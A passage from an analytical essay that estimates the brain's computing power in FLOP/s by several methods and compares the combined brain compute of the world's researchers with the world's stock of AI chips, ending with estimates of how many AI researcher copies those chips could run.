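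Anders Sandberg, who commented alongside Hanson (1998) in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain. The retina is a highly optimized, repetitive structure that has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that may compute more in the same space. Sandberg also wanted to scale by neurons instead of volume, and concluded that Moravec's total might be ten to a hundred times too small. He seems to be mistaken on that point, since a smaller multiplier gives a smaller total, 10^12 to 10^13. Moravec defended volume by arguing that two small neurons can evolve as easily as one twice the size, and use the same energy and materials. He admitted that he couldn't tell whether scaling up from the retina gives a total that is too high or too low. Vision is so important that the retina may have evolved unusually dense computation, but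 the need to stay transparent may also have ruled out better designs.

The starting figure of 10^9 covers only the detection of edges and motion. Retinas also anticipate where a moving object is heading, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, adjust to light levels that vary about a billionfold over a day, and suppress blur during rapid eye movements.

More recent models are built to predict the ganglion cells' actual spikes. Carlsmith examines two, both neural networks. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) trained a three-layer network on salamander retinas viewing natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with a reliability of about 0.8 for the retina itself. Batty and colleagues (2017) used primate cells, and their network captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

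The salamander network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP to predict one second of one cell's activity. Most of this computation processes the image, and many cells can share it. If 2,500 cells share it, the network uses about 10^7 FLOP/s per cell, or 10^13 FLOP/s for a retina with a million cells. If only the 5 to 15 cells of a typical experiment share it, the figures would be about 200 times higher. The primate network uses about 10^8 FLOP/s, which gives 10^14 FLOP/s for the retina if each cell needs its own copy. Scaling the 10^13 and 10^14 estimates up by 10^3 to 10^6 gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain.

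So these networks need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec allowed for the same tissue. Carlsmith counts this as weak evidence that the neuron-and-synapse range is too low. He would be somewhat surprised if the functions Moravec left out explained the whole gap. Some of the gap may arise because the networks have to predict exact spike trains rather than extract the useful information in an image. No one has shown that the networks need to be this big. An image classifier that takes in about 60 times as many input values as the salamander network can run ten times a second with half the computation. But both retina networks received only small black-and-white images from a narrow range of scenes, so a full replacement for the retina might need more computation than they do.

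### The visual cortex

Image classifiers also allow a comparison with the visual cortex, the brain region that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and the correct label is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time, roughly the score of a person who attempted the same test. The model uses about 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

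Getting from there to the whole brain takes two more numbers:

brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × (extra computation needed to match people fully) ÷ (share of the brain's capacity that does this job)

The share depends on the size of the visual cortex and on how much of its capacity is used for anything like classifying images. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex holds 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons. For a conservative case, he uses only the primary visual cortex (V1), which does early visual processing and holds 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons.

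| Tissue assumed to do the classifier's job | Share of the whole brain | Extra computation needed | FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the visual cortex | 0.1% to 1% | 10 times | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| 1% of the visual cortex | 0.01% to 0.1% | 100 times | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| 1% of V1 | 0.003% to 0.03% | 1,000 times | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

Most of the spread comes from guesses. If the classifier replaced the entire visual cortex and needed no improvement, the formula would give 10^11 to 10^12. The assumptions in the top row raise that a hundredfold, and those in the bottom row raise it about 300,000-fold. Carlsmith says openly that he made these numbers up and that the factor of 1,000 in particular has almost no basis.

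There are good reasons to include some extra factor. A typical classifier receives about 150,000 input values, while the optic nerve has a million fibers. People can recognize far more than 1,000 kinds of thing, including individual objects such as a favorite mug. The performance of classifiers from that period also fell by 40% to 45% on ObjectNet, a set of unfamiliar photographs designed to remove helpful regularities. A network that performed better on it needed about 100 times the computation of EfficientNet-B2. The choice of task also matters. A network optimized for locating several objects in a picture used 300 times as much computation per image as the classifier.

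As for the share, some evidence suggests that classifiers and the visual cortex process images in similar ways. Cadena and colleagues (2019) found that a network trained only to classify photographs accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the firing of neurons in monkey V1. But the image shown explained more than 15% of the variation in only about half of the recorded neurons, and an average of about 28% in those neurons. Multiplying the three figures suggests that the classifier's features explain about 7% of the variation in V1 activity, and on that measure a share of 1% looks cautious.

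The comparison becomes doubtful for the other 93%. V1 activity in mice also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is in a maze. Human V1 fills in missing steps of an interrupted motion. Neurons in the visual cortex keep learning, while an ordinary classifier's weights stay fixed after training. Vision also lets people perceive a three-dimensional world and some of what they could do in it, and a label on a photograph captures very little of that. Carlsmith wonders whether asking what share of the visual cortex a classifier replaces is like asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

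Even so, he concludes that the neuron-and-synapse range is probably not much too low. For the total to be well above 10^17 FLOP/s, the classifier would have to use only a thousandth of the computation needed to replace 1% of V1, which seems unlikely.

Comparisons with other skills have given lower totals. Eric Drexler took a speech recognizer that ran at 10^9 FLOP/s, equated it with at least 0.1% of the brain, and got at most 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A translation system that ran at 10^11 FLOP/s, equated with 1% of the brain, gave 10^13. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, he concluded overall that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10^15 FLOP/s. These were narrow systems, however, and the relevant comparison for premise 4 is with a system that does research.

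### The energy limit

A physical limit could in principle replace this guesswork. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Erasing a bit forces something that could have been in either of two states into a single known one. This reduces the number of arrangements the memory could be in, and the second law of thermodynamics requires a matching increase in disorder elsewhere, which the computer produces by giving off heat. The minimum energy per bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69.

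For a brain, the sum goes as follows:

- At body temperature, 310 kelvin, erasing a bit takes at least 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.69, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules.
- The brain uses about 20 watts, which is 20 joules per second.
- Dividing one by the other gives at most 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second.

Perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes into upkeep such as making proteins, but a correction of that size hardly matters here.

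This implies a limit on FLOP/s for an ordinary computer. Adding two 8-bit numbers produces one 8-bit result, so unless the computer saves its inputs, it erases at least 8 bits. With the brain's power supply and temperature, it could do at most about 10^21 such operations per second. Current circuits for 8-bit multiplication erase around 512 bits, which lowers the maximum to about 10^19. Real chips are far from these limits, and the V100 uses about a billion times Landauer's minimum energy for each FLOP.

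However, the principle limits only erasures, and a computer can do many operations between one erasure and the next. An operation erases nothing if its input can be reconstructed from its output. Multiplication can meet this condition if the computer keeps one of the two numbers. Splitting a large number into its two prime factors takes a vast amount of arithmetic, but multiplying the factors recovers the original number, so in theory the whole calculation needs no erasure. A brain that worked this way could do far more than 7 × 10^21 operations per second on 20 watts.

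Capping FLOP/s therefore requires assuming that each useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit, or wastes at least as much energy as erasing one would, and that a single FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident of something like this. Reversible computers are extremely hard to build, and the brain seems unlikely to be one because it is warm and noisy and sends many of its signals by chemical diffusion. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, was less sure. He thought that nearly reversible processes might play some part in the brain's computation, given how little anyone knows about it.

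A related argument counts molecules of ATP, the fuel that cells run on, instead of using Landauer's principle. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 of them per second, so if every useful operation takes at least one, the limit is around 10^20 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano was very confident that each operation takes at least ten, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds arguments of this sort more persuasive than the one based on Landauer's principle, and he thinks 10^20 or 10^21 FLOP/s is probably more than enough.

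A limit this high does not support a jump in research output, because matching a single brain at 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s would take seven million H100s. The limit is more useful for testing very high estimates, such as the 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s obtained by fitting a seven-layer network to every neuron. If the brain did that much irreversible 8-bit arithmetic, it would need more than twice its energy supply even at Landauer's minimum, so a real neuron must get its results in a way that uses less energy.

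### Communication and memory

Another approach compares how fast brains and computers move information. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) argues that this is easier to estimate in a brain than the number of operations, because spikes carry most long-distance messages and it is fairly clear how much information a spike contains. For instance, if a neuron fires about once a second and the timing is precise to a millisecond, each spike picks out one of 1,000 possible moments, which conveys about 10 bits.

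Assuming 10 bits per spike, Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. The V100 moves ten times the first amount to and from its memory, and 300 times the second on and off the chip. If two machines are about equally good at communication, the best guess may be that they have about equal computing power. Because the V100 moves more data than the brain, this would put the brain's computing power at or below the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

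The same reasoning gives a very different answer when applied to memory. At about one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes, and matching that takes 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Together, those chips would provide 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, whether or not the brain's work requires that much arithmetic. In 1998 the two measures seemed to agree. Moravec observed that computers had long had about one byte of memory for each instruction per second, so a machine took about a second to run through its memory once. His own figures for the brain, 10^14 bytes and 10^14 instructions per second, fit that pattern. For the V100 the equivalent time is about 0.0003 seconds, because AI chips' arithmetic speed has grown much faster than their memory.

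AI Impacts measures communication in traversed edges per second, or TEPS, a unit from a standard test for supercomputers. The test uses an enormous random network of points joined by links called edges. The computer starts from one point and follows the edges outward until it has searched the network, and its score is the number of edges it follows per second. This involves very little arithmetic, and the computer spends most of its time fetching data from scattered places in memory or from other processors.

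The test can't be run on a brain, but the brain's TEPS can be estimated by treating neurons as points, synapses as edges, and each spike arriving at a synapse as one traversal. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each receiving between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, the estimate is between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. The comparison is loose because the largest networks in the test had about twenty times as many points as the brain has neurons, but only 32 edges per point on average, against several thousand for a neuron. AI Impacts expects these differences to matter little, and thinks a random network may be harder to search than the brain's, where more connections are probably local.

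In 2014 the best supercomputer scored 2.3 × 10^13, just inside the brain's range. NVIDIA has since announced a record of 4.1 × 10^14, set by a cluster of 8,192 H100s. That is 5 × 10^10 per chip, so matching one brain would take roughly 360 to 13,000 H100s, even though a single H100 provides the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough. If AI researchers had to work like brains, passing signals between scattered connections, memory and bandwidth would limit the number of copies long before arithmetic did.

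Engineers take trouble to design AI models so that a chip can process large, regular blocks of numbers and do many operations on each piece of data it fetches. Badly arranged data can waste almost all of a machine's capacity. In his exchange with Hanson, Moravec recalled spending part of 1992 trying to fit a robot mapping program onto a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. The program had to line up two grids repeatedly, and communication delays limited it to about 40 million instructions per second, compared with 20 million on his desktop workstation.

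AI Impacts also converts the brain's TEPS into FLOP/s. Eight large supercomputers had a fairly steady ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, which would give the brain 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But the H100 cluster, at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, has about 20,000 FLOP/s per TEPS, which would give the brain 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP/s. Part of the increase is an artifact, because the supercomputer figures are for operations on longer numbers than the H100 figure. Still, only the computers differ between the two calculations, so the ratio probably reveals little about the brain.

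### The estimates together

| Basis | FLOP/s for one brain | What it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons and synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 | Little computation per spike |
| Retina, Moravec's method | 10^12 to 10^15 | Edges and motion being most of what a retina does |
| Retina, neural-network models | 10^16 to 10^20 | The networks being no larger than necessary |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Guesses about the share of the brain and human-level accuracy |
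| Energy, one bit erased per operation | at most 7 × 10^21 | The brain not computing reversibly |
| Energy, one ATP molecule per operation | at most 10^20 | No useful operation costing less |
| Bandwidth compared with a V100 | at most 10^14 | Brain and chip being equally well balanced |
| TEPS, with the older supercomputers' ratio | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | The same |

The eight rows share inputs and assumptions, so the evidence is narrower than it looks. The TEPS estimate and the neuron-and-synapse sum both start with the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second, but the TEPS estimate allows 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of 1 to 100. An error in the firing rate would therefore affect both, as well as the bandwidth figures. Lennie derived his low value for that rate from the brain's energy supply, which also sets the Landauer limit. The retina and visual cortex estimates both treat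 visual tissue as typical and scale up to the whole brain using counts of cells, synapses or something similar. Carlsmith also chose many of the uncertain inputs himself, so his sense of a plausible answer may have pulled some of the rows closer together.

The two most independent pieces of evidence are the energy argument and the amount of computation that working vision programs use, which doesn't depend on any theory of what neurons do. The vision programs make it hard to believe that the brain needs vastly more than 10^17 FLOP/s, unless the tasks they leave out are much more demanding than the ones they perform. The energy argument makes anything above about 10^21 FLOP/s unlikely. Neither can distinguish 10^14 from 10^17 FLOP/s, a thousandfold difference in how many AI researchers a given stock of chips could run.

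Based on all of this evidence, Carlsmith judges that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. The lower figure is the middle of the neuron-and-synapse range, and the higher one matches the energy limit for 8-bit arithmetic. He didn't combine the rows with a formula, and the probabilities are his personal degrees of belief. They are consistent with a chance of almost one half that 10^15 is too little, and they don't show how that chance is divided over the millionfold gap between the two figures. An argument that treats 10^15 as a measurement leaves out most of what he concluded.

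Published estimates vary much more widely. Grace (2016), in *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?*, gave a range of about 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18, and warned that the estimates were very inaccurate. The fuller list from AI Impacts runs from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. AI Impacts has not reviewed the listed figures and finds some implausible at first sight.

Some of the high figures are for simulating a brain rather than matching its abilities. On that list, Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the brain as a network of spiking neurons takes 10^18 FLOP/s, modeling the cells' detailed electrical behavior takes 10^22, and including their metabolism takes 10^25. The last figure is more than a thousand times the number of bits the brain could erase in a second.

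The median of such a mixture is a poor guide to what AI research would need, and 10^15 is a better central guess. But 10^18 isn't absurd, since it falls within the range given by neural-network models of the retina. If 10^18 were right, the 18 million H100-equivalents in existence at the end of 2025 could do the arithmetic of only 18,000 brains.

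## The computing power of the world's researchers set against AI chips

Premises 2 and 3 use the estimate for one brain to compare the total computing power of all researchers' brains with that of all the world's AI chips. Government surveys and chip makers' accounts give a fairly good idea of how many researchers and chips there are, so most of the uncertainty in the comparison still comes from the estimate for one brain.

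### Nine million researchers

Governments count researchers in full-time equivalents. Our World in Data (2026), which republishes UNESCO's figures, defines the measure as the hours people spend on research and development, divided by the hours conventionally worked in the same period. Someone who teaches for half the week and does research for the other half counts as half a researcher. The surveys cover public and private employers and count researchers in every field equally, including the social sciences, humanities and arts.

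UNESCO put the number of researchers worldwide at 7.8 million for 2013. According to *How many people in the world do research and development?*, this is surely an undercount, because it relies on what firms report in the G20 group of large economies, only a tenth of all countries. The undercount is probably much smaller than that suggests, since most researchers work in China, the United States, the European Union, Japan and India, which are all in the G20. The number of scientists rose by 13.7% between 2014 and 2018, according to UNESCO findings reported in Global Issues' *UNESCO report highlights need for greater investment, diversity in science* (2021). Adding that growth to the 2013 figure gives 8.9 million. If the number has kept growing by 3% or 4% a year, it is now around 12 million, but nine million is the latest total based on official figures, and a third more people would hardly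 change the comparison.

At Carlsmith's central figure for one brain, the sum is:

9 × 10^6 brains × 10^15 FLOP/s = 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or about 10^22

Estimates based on counting neurons and synapses range from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, which puts the total for the world's researchers at about 10^20 to 10^24 FLOP/s.

These totals assume that every researcher's brain works on research all the time. A full-time researcher works perhaps 1,800 of the 8,760 hours in a year, whereas a chip can run day and night. Counting only hours worked, nine million researchers average about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP/s over the year, a fifth of the first figure.

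### The stock of chips and its growth

Epoch AI's total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents dates from January 8, 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The article also says the hardware needs over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses. Nine million brains at 20 watts each use 0.18 gigawatts.

By May the estimate had risen. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025, 16 million by the end of September and 20 million by the end of the year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the total grew 2.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026, which implies about 31 million by the middle of 2026. Adding up quarterly sales gives the same figure. The last quarter of 2025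 added 4 million, and You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or about 26% a quarter. The first half of 2026 should therefore have added another 11 million, and at that pace the total would approach 50 million by the end of the year. At least one large supplier has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's chips, doubled the computing power it shipped between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

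Growth was faster in earlier years. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimated that new additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023. They see some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Spending also limits growth. Epoch AI expects spending on AI data centers and chips to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and doubts that growth at recent rates can last for many more years unless AI itself makes the economy grow much faster.

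The total can be converted into FLOP/s using the H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists as 1,979 trillion operations per second, or about 2 × 10^15. The rule of one H100 per brain was based on a figure half as large, roughly the chip's speed on 16-bit numbers. The 8-bit figure seems fair here because Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough for synapses, and AI developers now use it widely. At the 8-bit speed, the January total comes to 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s and the mid-2026 total to 6 × 10^22.

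The count could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, the margin Epoch AI gives for most of its sales estimates. It leaves out smaller chip makers, which makes it slightly too low. It also includes chips that have worn out, but this matters little because most of the world's AI computing power comes from chips less than two years old.

Two corrections make more difference. Chips take time to install, so some of those in the total are not yet running. If the delay is three months, only 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, or four-fifths, were in operation. The chips that are running also fall short of their peak speed. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) modelled how fast Nvidia chips should run the language model Kimi K2.5, then adjusted the model to match 111 real test runs. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their peak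 speed when arithmetic was the limit. When memory was the limit, as it usually is while a language model writes its answer, they reached only 30% of their peak rate for moving data, and their arithmetic units were partly idle. Four-fifths of 65% is about half, so a realistic figure for the middle of 2026 is roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. It could be lower for work that depends heavily on memory.

### How many brains that makes

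The last column of the table divides the realistic total by the computing power of all human research, counted by hours worked.

| FLOP/s for one brain | Brains at peak, January 2026 count | Brains at peak, mid-2026 | Brains at realistic utilization, mid-2026 | Multiple of the world's research hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 3 billion | 6 billion | 3 billion | 1,700 |
| 10^15 | 30 million | 60 million | 30 million | 17 |
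| 10^17 | 300,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 | 0.17 |

The choice between 10^13 and 10^17 changes the answer by a factor of 10,000, far more than any other assumption does. Counting brain for brain divides the last column by five, using peak speeds doubles it, and assuming 12 million researchers lowers it by a quarter.

The two totals would be equal if each brain used about 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, comparing by hours worked, or 3.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, comparing brain for brain. Both figures are above Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15, so premise 3 probably holds for arithmetic. This is far from certain, because the range of estimates for the brain extends well above both figures.

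That break-even point also rises with the stock of chips, by a factor of about 2.6 a year. If growth continued at that rate, it would pass 10^17 FLOP/s per brain in 2028 and 10^18 around the end of 2030. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, nine million brains come to 4.5 million H100-equivalents at peak, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had more than that before the end of 2024. Passing that level did not by itself increase research output, because no AI system could then do a researcher's whole job. If the argument for a jump is right, the hardware overhang has been growing since then.

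Grace did a similar calculation in 2016 for all the world's computing hardware, which then totalled between 2 × 10^20 and 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s. At the median published estimate of 10^18 FLOP/s per brain, this was enough for about a hundred to a thousand brains. Grace compared that with the staff of a project with an annual wage bill of a few hundred million dollars, which "would really be something" but would not outweigh everything else in the world. At the same estimate per brain, the peak performance of AI chips alone is now enough for 60,000 brains. Most of Grace's projections assumed that hardware would grow by 25% a year, or about ninefold in a decade. AI chips alone now supply 40 to 300 times the 2016 total, although part of that increase comes from counting operations on lower-precision numbers.

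These comparisons assume that arithmetic is the scarce resource. If chips are instead measured by how fast they can follow connections through a large network, it takes 360 to 13,000 H100s to match one brain. By that measure, 31 million H100-equivalents equal only 2,400 to 86,000 brains, which is less than a twentieth of the world's researchers even by hours worked. If an AI system worked like a brain, premise 3 would therefore remain false for years. Current AI models avoid most of this scattered communication, but memory still matters a good deal.

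Li estimates that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their peak arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the estimates, the 4.6-fold figure comes from an index of how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent has 262,000 tokens of earlier material in memory. That number depends on the size and speed of the memory and the links between chips, as well as on arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips supplied about 73% of the world's capacity on this index but only half of its peak arithmetic. The index also has problems, since one Blackwell chip reached only about half the calculated speed in a test with a real model. Still, two stocks of chips with the same FLOP/s can support very different numbers of AI workers.

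### AI research and a single company

The comparison is much more lopsided for a small field. AI research employs thousands to tens of thousands of people, depending on who counts as a researcher. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, 10,000 researchers total 10^19 FLOP/s, which about 8,000 H100s running at 65% of peak could supply. At 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, it would take 780,000 H100s, still a small part of the world's stock.

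OpenAI alone has more than that. It disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used this figure, the power draw of each type of Nvidia server and the mix of chips Nvidia was selling to estimate that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. As a check, Epoch AI also made an estimate from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing that year, and got 1.64 million. It estimates that Anthropic has over a million.

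At 65% of peak, OpenAI's chips supply about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If a brain needs 10^15 FLOP/s, that is enough to run 2.2 million brains around the clock, for as many total hours as 11 million full-time researchers work. By this estimate, one company could already match the research hours of the whole world. If a brain needs 10^17 FLOP/s, the chips could run 22,000 brains, equal in hours to about 110,000 researchers, which is still more than the tens of thousands of people in AI research.

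The claim about AI research therefore holds for every estimate from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, but the claim about all of science fails near the top of that range. Only much higher estimates would overturn the claim about AI research. At 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, an estimate based on fitting a deep network to every neuron, all of OpenAI's chips together would have the computing power of a single brain.

But a company can't use all its chips this way without giving up most of its other work. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving customers and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its models. If OpenAI gave a quarter of its chips to AI researchers, the low end of the range would fall to about 27,000 full-time researchers,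 which would still be a large staff but no longer clearly larger than the field.

The world's total computing power is even harder to devote to one use. Epoch AI thinks that the five developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI divisions of Google and Meta) had less than half of it between them at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs other kinds of AI, including the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media. Owners could rent these chips out to run AI researchers if that paid better, and some already rent out capacity. In 2026, for example, xAI agreed to rent a whole data center of about 300,000 H100-equivalents to Anthropic, a competitor. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. An AI research workforce would therefore be spread much less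 evenly around the world than the human one.

### What the human total measures

An estimate of the total computing power of researchers' brains includes everything those brains do, such as keeping the body upright. Leaving out the cerebellum, which a mathematician may hardly need for their work, could cut a total based on neuron counts to a fifth. Vision is harder to leave out, because researchers read graphs, look through microscopes and picture shapes. Laboratory scientists also need their hands, so an AI system would need robots or human assistants as well as chips to do their work.

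Counting only working hours may correct too much, because it treats sleep and free time as irrelevant to research. Sleep affects how well people learn, and researchers often have ideas outside the office, so some of the four-fifths of the year that the correction removes must contribute. The right figure is somewhere between 1.8 × 10^21 and 9 × 10^21 FLOP/s, but nobody has a good way to determine where in that range it falls.

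Neither figure includes the time it takes to become a researcher. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 30 years, and every new researcher has to go through those years. The world's chips could do 10^24 FLOP in about half a minute. Developers use far more computation than that to train a leading model, because their methods need far more examples than a child does, but they have to train it only once for all its copies. The comparison of running totals leaves out this advantage for AI.

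The human total also treats each researcher as working alone. The nine million researchers rely on technicians, libraries, telescopes, hospitals that recruit patients for trials, colleagues who check their results, and computers, whose arithmetic isn't in the total. A chip that matches a researcher's brain has none of these unless someone provides them. Copies of an AI system could use the existing instruments, but they would compete with the people who use them now.

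Output is also uneven, with a small share of researchers writing a large share of the work that others build on. Suppose that a tenth of researchers produce half of the important results. On average, each of them produces five times as many as the average researcher and nine times as many as someone in the other nine-tenths. Their brains run on about the same 20 watts and have about as many synapses as anyone else's. Computing power can't explain the difference in output, so adding up the computing power of researchers' brains is a poor way to estimate how much science gets done. The value of an AI workforce therefore depends on which researchers the AI can match. By this method, a million copies of an average researcher would need the same number of chips as a million copies of one of the best.

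For these reasons, a brain total estimates how much computation researchers' brains do during research, not how much science needs. Better methods might lead to the same discoveries with much less thinking, and in many fields no amount of thinking would be enough without measurements.

AI research shows the difference most clearly, because its experiments are computations. Anthropic had over a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If it used two-thirds of them for research and development, as its spending in the following months suggests, those chips had a peak speed of about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Most of that computing power goes to training runs and experiments. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, AI that did all the thinking of 10,000 researchers would need another 10^19 FLOP/s, less than 1% of what the company already uses for research.

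## How many AI researchers the chips could run

Dividing the computing power of the world's chips by Carlsmith's central estimate gives about 30 million brains, but the AI researchers running on those chips would most likely be language models rather than brains. Anyone who knows a language model's size can work out how much computation it takes to write a token, and forecasters have used this to count AI workers more directly. Some calculate how many copies of a model could run on the hardware that trained it. Others add up the tokens a company's chips produce in a day, then divide by the tokens a person thinks in a day, or by the tokens a model needs to do a day of human work. For the same chips, estimates from these methods and from Carlsmith's figure range from a few hundred thousand workers to 80 million.

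### Copies on the training hardware

The earlier estimates were made before anyone could measure such a workforce, and they start from the hardware that is available once training ends. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy imagined that a system able to do any remote worker's job would arrive around 2036. Using training and running costs from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, he concluded that the computing power used for training could afterward run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population.

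The method divides the FLOP used in training by the FLOP one copy uses in a year. For example, if training took 10^30 FLOP and a copy ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, the result would be about 300 million copies. Both inputs were guesses about a system that did not exist.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, applied the idea in 2023 to a real model, OpenAI's GPT-4:

- Training took an estimated 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the hardware must have delivered about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.
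- A model does about two operations per parameter (one of its adjustable numbers) for each token it writes. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, so Davidson inferred 5 × 10^11 parameters from the amount of training. That makes 10^12 FLOP per token.
- The training hardware could therefore write 3 million tokens a second.
- At 10 tokens a second each, that is 300,000 copies.

Davidson expected the number of copies to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. He assumed that each new model would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data. Training would then take a hundred times as much computation, but running a copy would take only ten times as much.

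Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, less than Davidson's figure for GPT-4. By the autumn of 2025 OpenAI's models were producing about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million a second. At Davidson's rate of 10 tokens a second per copy, that is 22 million copies, seven times his forecast. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference because it counts all the chips OpenAI used to run models, not just one training cluster, but the forecast was clearly not too high.

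Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder forecast in June 2024. He assumed that the best models' price per token would stay about level as they improved, because more efficient methods would offset their greater size. GPT-4 already cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its release. He therefore expected perhaps 100 million "human-equivalents", soon running at ten or more times human speed.

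The best-known estimate is from Amodei, who wrote in October 2024, as chief executive of Anthropic, that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it. He thought this number matched the size of the clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he called the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Multiplying the instances by their speed gives the equivalent of tens to hundreds of millions of human workers, though Amodei explained the numbers only briefly.

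### Tokens a person thinks and tokens a task takes

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks GPT-5 could do. To do this, it first estimated the number of tokens in two ways.

Epoch AI based one estimate on the number of chips. OpenAI then had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used about 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models. Chips running language models spend much of their time waiting for data, so Epoch AI assumed that they reached only 5% to 30% of their peak speed. At that speed, the chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough to process very roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day at 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token.

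The other approach started from usage. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for businesses that connect their own software to the model brings the total to 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median estimate of 19 trillion.

Epoch AI then estimated how many tokens' worth of thinking a person does in a workday. People think much more than they write or say, so it used a thinking speed of 380 words a minute. That is about 500 tokens a minute, or 240,000 in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

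This treats a GPT-5 token as equal to a token of human thought, but there is little reason to expect the two to be equivalent. Judging by thinking time, GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need. On other tasks, it writes out long chains of reasoning to reach something a person sees at a glance. Much human thought also isn't verbal. A chemist picturing how two molecules fit together, for example, isn't producing words at any particular rate.

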